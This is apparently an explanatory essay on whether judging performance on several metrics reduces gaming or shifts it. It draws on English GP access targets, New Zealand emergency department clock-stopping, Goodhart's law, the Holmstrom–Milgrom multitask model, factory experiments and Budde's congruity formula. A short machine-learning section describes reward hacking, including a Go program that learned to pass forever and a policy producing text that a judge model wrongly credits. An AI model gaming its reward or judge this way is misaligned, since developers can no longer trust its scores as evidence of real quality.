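# Does judging performance on several metrics at once reduce gaming or move it elsewhere?

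## What gaming is and why people add metrics

Governments, companies and AI developers often attach rewards to a metric, a number that stands in for some quality of performance. The metric becomes a target once a payment, penalty or ranking depends on it. Whoever is judged by it may then game it, which means raising the number in ways that do nothing for the goal behind it. A common remedy is to reward several metrics instead of one.

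In the 2000s, the British government wanted patients in England to be able to see a general practitioner (GP) within 48 hours, and from 2004 it paid practices for meeting that target. *Patient experience of access to primary care* (Kontopantelis, Roland and Reeves, 2010) recounts that many practices adopted a booking system that matched each day's appointments to that day's demand, and many also cut the number of appointments that patients could book in advance. This left more appointments free for people who called that day, which improved the 48-hour figure but made it harder to book for the following week. *The patient will see you now* (Ward) describes practices telling patients who wanted a later appointment to call back nearer the time, which left them unable to plan time off work. A Healthcare Commission survey of 117,000 patients found that 30% could not book more than two days ahead,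 according to Public Finance's *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (2005). The prime minister, Tony Blair, heard about the problem from a voter on television and said he was "absolutely astounded", HSJ reported (2005).

The Department of Health then added a second target. Its Improved Access Scheme rewarded practices for letting patients book ahead as well as for seeing them quickly. According to the trade magazine Management in Practice, the results of a patient survey determined how much participating practices earned. In the 2007/08 survey, 86.2% of patients who had tried to get an appointment within two days succeeded, as did 76.0% of those who had tried to book further ahead. The figure for booking ahead looks somewhat better than the 70% implied by the 2005 survey, though the two surveys are not strictly comparable.

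The Independent reported, with some scorn, that the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, had called it impractical to offer both instant access and advance booking. If the association was at least partly right and doctors' hours were close to fixed, the time for advance appointments was taken from something else, and a survey about access alone could not show what. The case leaves open whether adding targets reduces gaming or moves it elsewhere.

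### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Most of the vocabulary for discussing gaming comes from two statements made in the 1970s. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how central banks in several countries looked for monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation early in that decade and adopted them as targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down. One of the two statements came from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" in an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). In the same account he noted that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 might have weakened any of these relationships, but that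 the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, published his version in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), after presenting an earlier form of the paper in 1974. In what is now called Campbell's law, he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores and taught them the answers to items on the final test.

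### Who games, and how

Economists describe such arrangements as a relationship between a principal, who sets the rewards, and an agent, who responds to them. For the 48-hour target, the Department of Health was the principal and each practice was an agent. An agent can be a whole organisation with its own internal politics. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied four hospitals and attributed high levels of gaming more to the strategies of senior managers than to the motives of frontline staff.

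Effort substitution moves real work from unrewarded tasks to rewarded ones. The improvement on the metric is genuine, but the unrewarded tasks suffer, as advance booking did in England. James R. Martin's summary of V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on the dysfunctional consequences of performance measurement describes factory managers who neglected repairs and maintenance when under pressure to set monthly production records.

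Manipulation changes the recorded figure without changing the performance. From 2009, New Zealand required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. At all four hospitals that Tenbensel and colleagues studied, staff practised "clock-stopping", recording visits as over while patients were still in the department.

Selection means choosing cases that are easy to score well on. Ridgway described law-enforcement investigators who had a quota of eight cases a month. Towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases, while some urgent but difficult ones waited.

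Writers draw these boundaries differently. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, use "gaming" only for making measured performance look better than it is, and treat effort substitution as a separate problem. Using the word for all of these behaviours makes it easier to ask where distortion goes when the rewards change. The kinds still need separate treatment, because a remedy for one can miss another. For example, a metric for maintenance would have helped Ridgway's factory but would not stop a clerk from stopping a clock early.

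Not every target produces gaming. Kelman and Friedman studied all 155 English hospital trusts under a four-hour emergency target and found dramatic improvements, with no evidence of the distortions critics had predicted.

### The case for several metrics

In 1954, the management writer Peter Drucker called for "balanced stress on objectives" ranging from market standing and profitability to worker attitudes and public responsibility. The best-known scheme of this kind is the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial metrics for judging a manager or a business unit. Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. *Metrics Are the Means, Not the Ends* lists its four categories as financial results, customer satisfaction, internal processes, and innovation and learning. The argument for it is that financial figures alone leave out too much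 of what keeps a business healthy.

Another argument for adding metrics is that "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once", as Likierman wrote in a 2009 article. Thomas and Uminsky quote him in recommending a "slate of metrics". His example was the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, client service, mentoring and contribution to the community. He also cited SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that set metrics over three time horizons. Thomas and Uminsky present both as good practice but give no figures on how the lawyers or managers then behaved.

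Either argument can hold without the other. A scorecard may cover more of the job and still be easy to game if the added numbers are soft and self-reported. It may also be hard to game on every item it contains but leave out the item that matters most.

From the start, Ridgway had doubts about adding more measures. He argued that an employee judged on several separate measures has to decide whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another, and can relieve the pressure on one by easing off elsewhere. A composite score, which weights the measures and adds them up, reduces that temptation. But according to Martin's summary, a composite that the US Air Force used on its crews still brought tension, lower morale and distorted communication. Half a century ago, Campbell wrote that he was among those who assumed multiple indicators, all admittedly imperfect, would ease the problem, and he noted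 that Ridgway disagreed.

### Four possible results of adding a metric

An English practice that has just learned that advance booking will count towards its pay might reorganise to offer enough quick and advance appointments without letting anything else suffer, in which case gaming falls. It might instead find the time by shortening consultations, which moves the gaming to something the access survey did not cover. It might game every target a little, for instance by offering advance appointments only at hours few people want while still reserving most appointments for people who call that morning. Or it might put all its effort into whichever target is easiest to raise, honestly or not.

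| Result | Scores on the targets | Work outside the targets | Independent check of the recorded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming falls | Rise or hold | Holds or improves | Agrees with them |
| Gaming moves to what is unmeasured | Rise | Gets worse | Agrees with them |
| Gaming spreads over all the targets | Rise | May not change | Finds gaps on most targets |
| Gaming gathers on the cheapest target | Rise, mostly on one | May get worse | May find a large gap on that one |

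The target scores look much the same in every row, so better scores cannot show whether adding metrics reduced gaming or moved it elsewhere. A much larger rise in one score might mean that the agent focused on the target that took the least effort to meet, but it could also mean that one service was easier to improve. Evidence has to come from outside the reward system, either from a measure of some unrewarded quality or from a second record of the same events that the agent does not control. It also helps to compare the results with the period before the change or with similar agents who never faced the added metric.

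A hospital's score can rise through both real improvement and gaming. At one of four New Zealand hospitals studied by Tenbensel and colleagues, the share of patients staying no more than six hours rose from 55.5% in mid-2009 to 97.8% at the end of 2012. Some of that gain was real, but they concluded that across the study, gaming grew after the target had produced its genuine improvements. They detected the gaming from the recorded length of each stay. Among stays recorded at 360 to 369 minutes, roughly a tenth should be exactly 360. At one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011, which suggests that staff were recording exactly six hours for patients who had stayed longer.

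The English GP data are weaker evidence. Kontopantelis and colleagues found that practices with better reported access also scored higher on the Quality and Outcomes Framework, the points scheme that sets part of a practice's income, and had slightly lower rates of emergency admission. This is slight evidence against the idea that good access came at the expense of care. But well-run practices may do well at everything, and the framework is itself a set of rewarded metrics. Practices may also have reasons other than gaming to adopt same-day booking. A GP partner quoted in *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change* described moving to it during the COVID-19 pandemic, and conceded that it works less well for patients who want to book weeks ahead.

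### The same problem in machine learning

Training a machine-learning model usually means adjusting it until some number improves, so, as Thomas and Uminsky point out, a measure is the target from the start. In reinforcement learning, this number is called the reward. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The model being trained is called the policy because it can be viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. The developer corresponds to the principal and the policy to the agent, although the comparison holds even if the policy doesn't want anything.

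Reward hacking is gaming by a system trained to maximize a reward. The reward rises, but the intended quality does not. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in which the computer player learned to pass forever if the rules allowed passing.

Open-ended writing has no built-in score, so developers may write a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight on each, and have a second language model, the judge model, decide which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives 5 points for naming the most likely cause, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 out of 10. Each criterion is a metric with a reward attached, so a rubric is a set of targets much like Clifford Chance's. The policy can gain points by meeting a criterion or by producing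 text that the judge model wrongly accepts as meeting it.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which pursuing a metric can fail to advance the goal it stands for. In the regressional variant, picking the highest scorers on an imperfect metric also selects for errors that raised their scores, so they achieve less of the goal than their scores suggest. In the extremal variant, optimizing the metric leads to unusual conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds, as when wind speeds exceed what an instrument can record. In the causal variant, someone intervenes in a way that raises the metric without advancing the goal, or breaks the link between them. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals exploits the principal's reliance on the metric.

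Their analysis uses a single metric, and they add in a footnote that several metrics follow "similar dynamics". That may be too simple, because a second metric would have to do quite different things in different variants.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. A second measure, such as shooting accuracy, would help. If two metrics measure the same quality with unrelated errors, a lucky score on one will seldom coincide with a lucky score on the other. The harm from selecting on one metric depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, selecting hard on the metric does only mild damage. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge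 errors are more common than huge successes, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

In the extremal variant, another metric helps only if it records what goes wrong under unusual conditions that the principal may never have observed. In the causal variant, choosing a metric that helps depends on knowing the mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a learned reward may come to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Once a developer has noticed the problem, adding a criterion for brevity would counter it.

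Adding metrics is least promising against the adversarial variant, because the agent responds to the new metric as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not test this variant. The language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, and the paper cautioned that its results might break down for models that could.

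## How a rewarded task draws effort from an unrewarded one

Adding a metric can worsen performance on work that remains unmeasured, even if nobody falsifies a figure. The standard explanation comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies an agent with several tasks and a limited willingness to work. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage to a bonus based on only part of the job. The model gives conditions under which the opponents are right.

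### The Holmstrom–Milgrom model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. These efforts have a personal cost to the agent, C, and a benefit to the principal, B, which the principal may not be able to observe. In the simplest version, the principal sees a metric for each task, equal to the effort on that task plus a random error with variance σ². The larger the variance, the less precise the metric. For a task that nobody can measure, the variance is infinite.

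The principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit recorded on each metric. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this linear form suited piece rates and sales commissions best. They had shown earlier that it is the best contract if the agent adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results accumulate.

Given these rates, the agent raises effort on each task until one more unit would cost as much as it pays. The principal anticipates this and picks the rates that maximize B minus C minus a risk premium. The premium reflects the agent's dislike of the uncertain income that errors in the metrics create. The fixed sum only determines how the two parties divide the total.

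If effort on one task has no effect on the cost of another, and the errors are independent, the best rate for each task is:

α = B′ / (1 + r · C″ · σ²)

Here B′ is the value to the principal of one more unit of effort, r is the agent's aversion to risk, and C″ is how quickly the marginal cost of effort rises. If all three equal 1, the best rate is 0.5 when the variance is 1 and 0.2 when it is 4. The principal pays a lower rate on noisier metrics but can set each rate without considering the other tasks.

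This no longer works when tasks compete. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, for example because both use the same hours. They are complements if effort on one makes the other cheaper. Suppose there are two tasks, and only the first has a metric. The best rate on it is then:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of each task, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with effort on it, and C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The numerator is the net value to the principal of an extra unit of the measured task, which is worth B₁ but displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of the unmeasured task, each worth B₂.

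Suppose a metric has no error, and B₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5. If the unmeasured task is also worth 1 per unit, the best rate is 0.5, half what it would be if the tasks were independent. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 per unit, the best rate is zero. Above 2, the formula gives a negative rate, which would fine the agent for good measured performance. An agent who can freely lower the measured figure would do so to avoid the fine, so the principal would set the rate at zero. It can therefore be best not to reward measured performance on a task the principal wants done, even when the metric is perfectly accurate.

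Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure. The reverse also holds, which gives a precise argument for adding metrics. A good metric for the neglected activity lets the principal reward it and makes it safer to reward the first activity more strongly.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom used home remodelling to show that it can be best to offer no incentive pay at all. Homeowners hate delays, and a contract could easily include a bonus for finishing on time, yet few do. In the model, the contractor divides attention between timely completion, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot. The result depends on three assumptions. The contractor's burden depends only on total attention, so the two uses of it are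 perfect substitutes. The contractor is happy to work up to some limit without extra pay. And a job done with no attention to the unmeasured side is worth nothing to the homeowner.

With a fixed wage, the contractor works up to that limit and is willing to divide the time however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for timeliness, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on anything else, so all the attention goes to speed and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for finishing on time would be no better, because the contractor would then ignore timeliness. The best contract therefore has no incentive component, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

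This all-or-nothing result requires perfect substitution. With a more general cost function, the best rate may be small instead of zero. The result also requires an agent who does some work without being paid for results. Earlier models usually left out such effort, which makes no difference with one task but matters with several, because a badly chosen bonus destroys that effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed remedies that don't add a metric. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another job with weak ones. It can also restrict competing activities, such as personal business on company time, or change who owns the assets. They pointed out that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra sale after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profits. Franchisees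 own the long-run value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it.

### A worked example with three tasks

Suppose an agent has three tasks and gets a personal benefit of 1 from each unit of effort on any of them, perhaps from professional pride. The total cost of effort is:

C = ½(t₁² + t₂² + t₃²) + 0.5(t₁t₂ + t₁t₃ + t₂t₃)

The second bracket makes the tasks substitutes. The agent chooses effort so that, for each task, 1 plus any pay for that task equals the effort on it plus half the combined effort on the other two. The table shows the results for this case and for one where −0.2 replaces 0.5, so that work on one task makes work on the others easier.

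| Pay per unit of effort | Efforts if tasks are substitutes (0.5) | Efforts if tasks are complements (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.67, 1.67, 1.67 |
| 0.4 on task 1 | 1.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.11, 1.78, 1.78 |
| 0.4 on tasks 1 and 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.22, 2.22, 1.89 |
| 0.2 on tasks 1 and 2 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 1.94, 1.94, 1.78 |
| 0.4 on all three | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 |

When the principal pays for task 1 alone, effort on each of the other two tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the principal notices the damage to task 2 and starts paying for it at the same rate, effort on it rises from 0.3 to 0.9, while effort on task 1 falls from 1.1 to 0.9. Effort on task 3, which still has no metric, falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The agent cares about task 3 as much as before, but now puts a combined 1.8 units of effort into the other two tasks, which raises the cost of even the first bit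 of effort on task 3 to 0.9, against a benefit of 1.

The fourth row shows that adding a second metric need not reduce effort on task 3. If the principal splits the original 0.4 between the two measured tasks instead of adding another 0.4, effort on task 3 stays at 0.3. In this example, effort on the unmeasured task always equals 0.5 minus half the sum of the pay rates, until it reaches zero. It therefore falls only when the total strength of the incentives on the other tasks rises. An organisation increases that total when it adds a target without weakening its existing ones, which may be the more common way of adding targets.

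Whether the neglect of task 3 hurts the principal depends on how the three efforts combine to produce the benefit. If the benefit is their sum, it rises from 1.5 to 1.7 with the first reward and to 1.9 with the second, so the principal gains despite the neglect. If the benefit is their product, so that a job with one part missing is worthless, it falls from 0.125 to 0.099 and then to 0.081. Paying 0.2 on each of two tasks would instead raise it to 0.147, and paying 0.4 on all three would raise it to 0.343.

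When tasks are complements, rewarding one increases effort on the others. For example, a teacher might find it easier to teach students to write well once they have mastered the basics. Paying for task 1 raises effort on each of the other two tasks from 1.67 to 1.78, and adding pay for task 2 raises effort on task 3 to 1.89. The effect of rewarding a task therefore depends heavily on whether the tasks in a given workplace are complements, and we can't tell that from theory alone.

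### Tests in factories and offices

The cleanest test is *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015), which reports experiments run between 2009 and 2012 at five firms in Fujian, China. The 126 workers packaged or assembled products such as clocks and GPS devices. The firms recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked the quality of at most 5% of units and did not record who had made the defective ones. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit in secret, so they could measure quality while workers believed nobody was watching it.

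After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day without one, in random order. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. It came to roughly 40% of base pay. Workers without the bonus received a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Compared with the baseline, hourly output rose by 25.6% under the bonus, which paid only for speed, and by 9.4% with the letter alone. Defects rose from 0.9% of the possible number in the baseline period to 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Comparing each worker with their own record, Hong and colleagues estimated that the defect rate was 72% higher under the bonus than with the letter. That estimate is less reliable than the raw averages, because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects.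 In the same analysis, the letter alone did not significantly raise defects, which suggests that people could work somewhat faster without getting sloppier.

Even so, the bonus was worthwhile for the firms on these figures, because defects were rare to begin with and output net of defects still rose. The workers behaved as the model predicts, but the benefit in this setting was closer to a sum than a product.

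Some of the factories also showed no clear loss of quality. Where workers normally earned a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percentage points more than the letter did, and the defect rate rose by 97%. Where they already earned a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7 points more, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. The journal version that Hong, Hossain and colleagues published in 2018 kept this contrast. They tentatively suggest that piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. If so, these workers barely responded to the bonus, and the result is weak evidence that a bonus that did raise output would leave quality unchanged. The researchers also could not assign base pay at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

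Hong and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had produced mixed results because managers in most of them could see the unrewarded work. A worker who expects to keep the job has reason to protect quality that the boss can observe, even if the contract doesn't cover it. In Edward Lazear's study of windscreen installers, workers on piece rates had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time, and the referees got much faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not fall, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. When Hossain and List ran a similar bonus experiment at one of the Chinese factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, they found no loss of quality.

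Hong and colleagues recommend that a principal who cannot pay for every part of a job should at least observe the unrewarded parts, and perhaps publicize the results. This adds a metric without making it a target. Publishing the results may make it a target anyway, since people can easily turn them into a ranking.

Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, found an outright exception. In their experiments, workers on a piece rate produced higher-quality work than workers on a flat wage, though the pay depended only on quantity. Their explanation is that workers don't know how closely the employer can monitor them. An employer who offers a piece rate seems confident of tracking output, so workers infer that the employer will notice bad work too. If this is right, the effect depends on what workers believe and should fade once they learn that nobody is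 checking. For the same reason, it matters that the inspections in Fujian were secret and that the workers there knew from experience how light the quality checks were.

### What happens when the neglected task gets a reward

The factory experiments rewarded one task and observed another. Cases where an organisation starts rewarding work it had neglected are more useful for judging the effect of adding metrics. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) summarizes a 2001 study of one such case by James Brickley and Jerold Zimmerman. Universities usually base promotions on research because teaching is harder to quantify, so academics, particularly younger ones, concentrate on research. In the early 1990s, the University of Rochester's Simon School of business changed its evaluations and rewards to improve teaching. Teaching quality improved significantly, and research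 output declined.

This matches the move from the second row of the table to the third, in which task 2 recovers partly at the expense of task 1. It is evidence that teaching and research are substitutes, at least in the short run and at a school where academics were already busy. But the comparison covers only one school before and after a change, so other developments in the same years could have contributed. The decline in research was also easy to notice because the school already counted publications. A decline in the third task, such as informal help to colleagues or students, would not have shown up in either figure.

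Bartel (2013) studied an international law firm that moved away from strong individual incentives and began to reward "leadership" activities that contribute to long-run profits. Management made the change because lawyers had been neglecting such work. Team leaders then spent more non-billable hours and passed billable work to their team members. The displaced work went to other people instead of being left undone, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's proposal to divide tasks between jobs, but an agent working alone can't hand work over in this way.

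### Choosing an agent who cares about the unmeasured task

In the worked example, the principal could also fix the problem by choosing a different agent instead of changing the rewards. Suppose the principal pays 0.4 on tasks 1 and 2 and still has no metric for task 3, but hires someone whose personal benefit from task 3 is 1.4 per unit instead of 1. This person puts 0.7 into each task, the same as if the principal had been able to pay for all three.

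Two papers develop a version of this idea for managers who divide a budget or other resource between two goals. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue that if one goal is much harder to measure, an organisation may do best with a manager who values that goal more than the organisation does. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) extend the argument and apply it to companies that pursue both profits and social impact. Job design can't help here, because the manager makes a single decision that can't be divided between two people.

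In their model, the manager privately learns how productive each use of the money would be, and strong incentives make the manager act on this knowledge. But the manager responds to what will raise the metrics, so strong incentives are useful only where a metric tracks real output well. The organisation therefore pays more for the well-measured goal, and on average the manager gives that goal too much money. Weaker incentives would reduce this imbalance but would also waste the manager's knowledge. Stronger incentives for the badly measured goal would mostly raise its metric rather than its real output. A manager who personally favours the badly measured goal offsets the imbalance, which lets the organisation keep the strong incentives.

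Suppose a hospital board wants a director to split a budget evenly between prevention and treatment unless there is good reason to do otherwise. The correlation between the metric and the true benefit is 0.1 for prevention and 0.9 for treatment, and every other parameter in the model is 1. If the director shares the board's preferences, the best pay rates are 0.18 for prevention and 0.32 for treatment, and prevention gets 37% of the budget on average. The board does best with a director who would give prevention 70% without incentives. It then sets the rates at 0.15 and 0.35, and prevention gets 50% on average, but the net value to the board rises by only about 1%. The director's bias corrects the average split, but the board has to compensate the director for regularly choosing allocations the director dislikes.

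Chaigneau and colleagues find that a biased manager is best only when one metric is better than the other. If both are equally good or equally bad, the best manager shares the principal's preferences. In their model, a metric's quality depends on its correlation with the true benefit and on how much the true benefit varies relative to the metric. The best degree of bias is smaller when managers are reluctant to depart from their own preferred split, because incentives then distort their choices less. It is also smaller when departures from the organisation's preferred split do the organisation more harm. Chaigneau and Sahuguet note that bias has no value if the manager knows nothing that the principal doesn't.

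The main model also assumes that the organisation can observe what candidates care about. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet consider the case where it cannot, and candidates signal their preferences by, for example, donating to charity or volunteering. Some candidates then exaggerate their preferences, so selecting on these signals encourages a new kind of gaming.

Both papers are theoretical. They cite companies that profess a social purpose but tie most executive pay to the share price, and argue that these companies may be pursuing that purpose by appointing managers who care about it. But a company that professed a purpose insincerely would have the same pay scheme. One could distinguish them by checking whether the companies least able to measure their impact appoint the managers who care about it most, as the theory predicts. If the theory is right, better measures of impact would give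 companies less reason to appoint such managers, because they could reward impact directly.

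## When an added metric removes distortion and when it adds manipulation

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest case, each metric depends only on chance and the agent's effort on one task. Real metrics often depend on several activities, some of which benefit only the agent. According to Thiele, AT&T once rewarded its software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and soon found that its programs were longer than necessary. In a 1994 article, the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie analysed "window dressing", an activity that raises the metric without adding value. The principal ends up rewarding this activity and must also pay the agent enough overall to make up for the effort it takes.

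Feltham and Xie called a metric congruent if the agent's activities affect it in the same proportions as they affect the value to the principal. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) described metrics by two numbers, one for risk and one for distortion, with the distortion measure based on an angle. Budde's *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (2007) extended that measure from one metric to a set.

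### Congruity of a single metric

Suppose a help desk employee can put effort into three activities: solving customers' problems, replying promptly, and closing unsolved tickets (false closure). The company values each unit of solving and of prompt replying at 1 and each false closure at 0, which gives the vector d = (1, 1, 0). Suppose also that it pays by the number of tickets closed. That number rises by 1 with each unit of solving or false closure and is unaffected by prompt replies, so its vector is y = (1, 0, 1).

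The angle between the two vectors is 60 degrees, so Baker's measure, the cosine of this angle, is 1/2. The cosine would be 1 if the vectors pointed in the same direction, and 0 if they were at right angles, in which case rewarding the metric would produce nothing of value. Budde squares the cosine to get the congruity, φ = 1/4.

The squared figure, congruity, is the share of the best possible surplus that the company can get with the metrics available. This assumes, as Budde does, that the employee doesn't mind risk and that the personal cost of effort is half the sum of the squared efforts. If the company could dictate the efforts, it would ask for one unit each of solving and prompt replying and no false closures. The value would be 2 and the cost 1, leaving a surplus of 1. If it instead pays a rate s per closed ticket, the employee puts s units of effort into solving and s into false closures.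 The value is then s and the cost is s², so the surplus is highest at a rate of 1/2, where it is 1/4.

### The formula for several metrics

For a set of metrics, Budde's formula is:

φ = d′Y(Y′Y)⁻¹Y′d / d′d

Y is a table whose columns are the metrics' vectors, and the prime mark swaps rows and columns. The numerator is easiest to read from the right. Y′d shows how strongly each metric responds to the efforts the principal wants. Multiplying by (Y′Y)⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the metrics respond to effort in general and for any overlap between them, which gives the best weights. Y turns these weights into the efforts the agent will choose, and multiplying by d gives the value of those efforts. Dividing by d′d, the value of the ideal efforts, gives φ.

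Suppose the help desk starts paying for a turnaround score as well. The score rises when the employee replies promptly, but also when they close tickets early, so its vector is (0, 1, 1). The best weight on each metric is 1/3. The table shows the resulting efforts and what would have happened if the company had added a different metric.

| Rewarded metrics | Best weights | Solving | Prompt replies | False closures | φ |
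|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Closures and turnaround | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Closures and first-reply time | 1/2, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Closures and customer survey | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Closures and audit | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Closures, turnaround and audit | 1, 1, −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding turnaround increases the value of the work from 1/2 to 2/3, but it also increases false closures from 1/2 to 2/3, because the same false closure earns money on both metrics. The company still gains overall. Getting some effort on both useful tasks costs less than getting it all on one, and that saving outweighs the extra effort wasted on false closures. An added metric can therefore be worth having even though it increases manipulation.

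A score for time to first reply, with vector (0, 1, 0), avoids this problem. False closures don't affect it, so they stay at 1/2 and congruity reaches 3/4. A survey of whether customers got a prompt reply and whether the desk closed their ticket too early works better still. Its vector is (0, 1, −1), so a false closure lowers the employee's survey score by as much as it raises their closure score.

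The company could also audit closed tickets by phoning customers and counting the false closures. This audit metric has the vector (0, 0, 1). Rewarding it alone would be pointless because it measures nothing the company values. But when the company pays 1 for each unit of closures and turnaround, each false closure earns 2. A fine of 2 for each false closure found in the audit removes that gain and raises congruity from 1/3 to 1. If the company had added the audit to closures alone, congruity would have risen only from 1/4 to 1/2. As Budde notes, how much a metric contributes can depend on which others are in the contract.

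### Why an added metric cannot lower congruity

With this cost function, the total surplus equals the best possible surplus minus half the squared distance between the agent's efforts and d. The principal therefore wants to bring the efforts as close to d as the metrics allow. A new metric makes new combinations of effort possible and rules out none, because the principal can always give it a weight of zero. The closest combination can't be further from d than before, so φ can't fall.

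A new metric helps if its score would change when the gap between the efforts the principal wants and the efforts it gets is closed. When closures are the only metric, that gap is (1/2, 1, −1/2), meaning too little solving, too few prompt replies and too many false closures. Closing it would raise the turnaround score by 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so turnaround should get a positive weight. It would lower the audit count by 1/2, so the audit should get a negative weight. A second count of closed tickets would not change, so adding it would not help.

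### When the weights are wrong

This guarantee holds only if the principal recalculates all the weights. When the help desk adds turnaround, it should cut the weight on closures from 1/2 to 1/3. If it keeps closures at 1/2 and gives turnaround the same weight, false closures rise from 1/2 to 1 and the surplus stays at 1/4, so the company gains nothing from the new metric.

Stronger incentives can make the new metric harmful. With a weight of 1 on closures alone, the employee's efforts are (1, 0, 1) and the surplus is 0. If the company adds turnaround at a weight of 1, the efforts become (1, 1, 2). The value is 2 and the cost is 3, so the surplus is −1. The company would have done better to leave the metric out, or to pay a flat salary and ask for no effort.

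The best weights also depend on how easy manipulation is. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) adapts the formula to tasks that differ in difficulty or make each other easier or harder. If false closures are a tenth as hard for the employee as honest work, the best weights on closures and turnaround fall from 1/3 to 1/21. Congruity is then only 0.048, barely above the 0.045 that closures alone would give. With the audit, the weights can stay at 1, 1 and −2, because a false closure earns nothing however easy it is. This helps considerably when the principal doesn't know how easily each agent can manipulate the figures.

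### Conditions for removing all distortion

Budde gives a condition under which a balanced scorecard removes all distortion. He defines a set of metrics as balanced if no change in the agent's efforts can alter one metric without changing the others or the value to the principal. Closures and turnaround are not balanced. The employee could do one unit less of solving and one unit more each of prompt replying and false closure. The value to the company and the closure count would stay the same, but the turnaround score would rise by 2. Adding the audit removes this opportunity, because the audit count would rise too.

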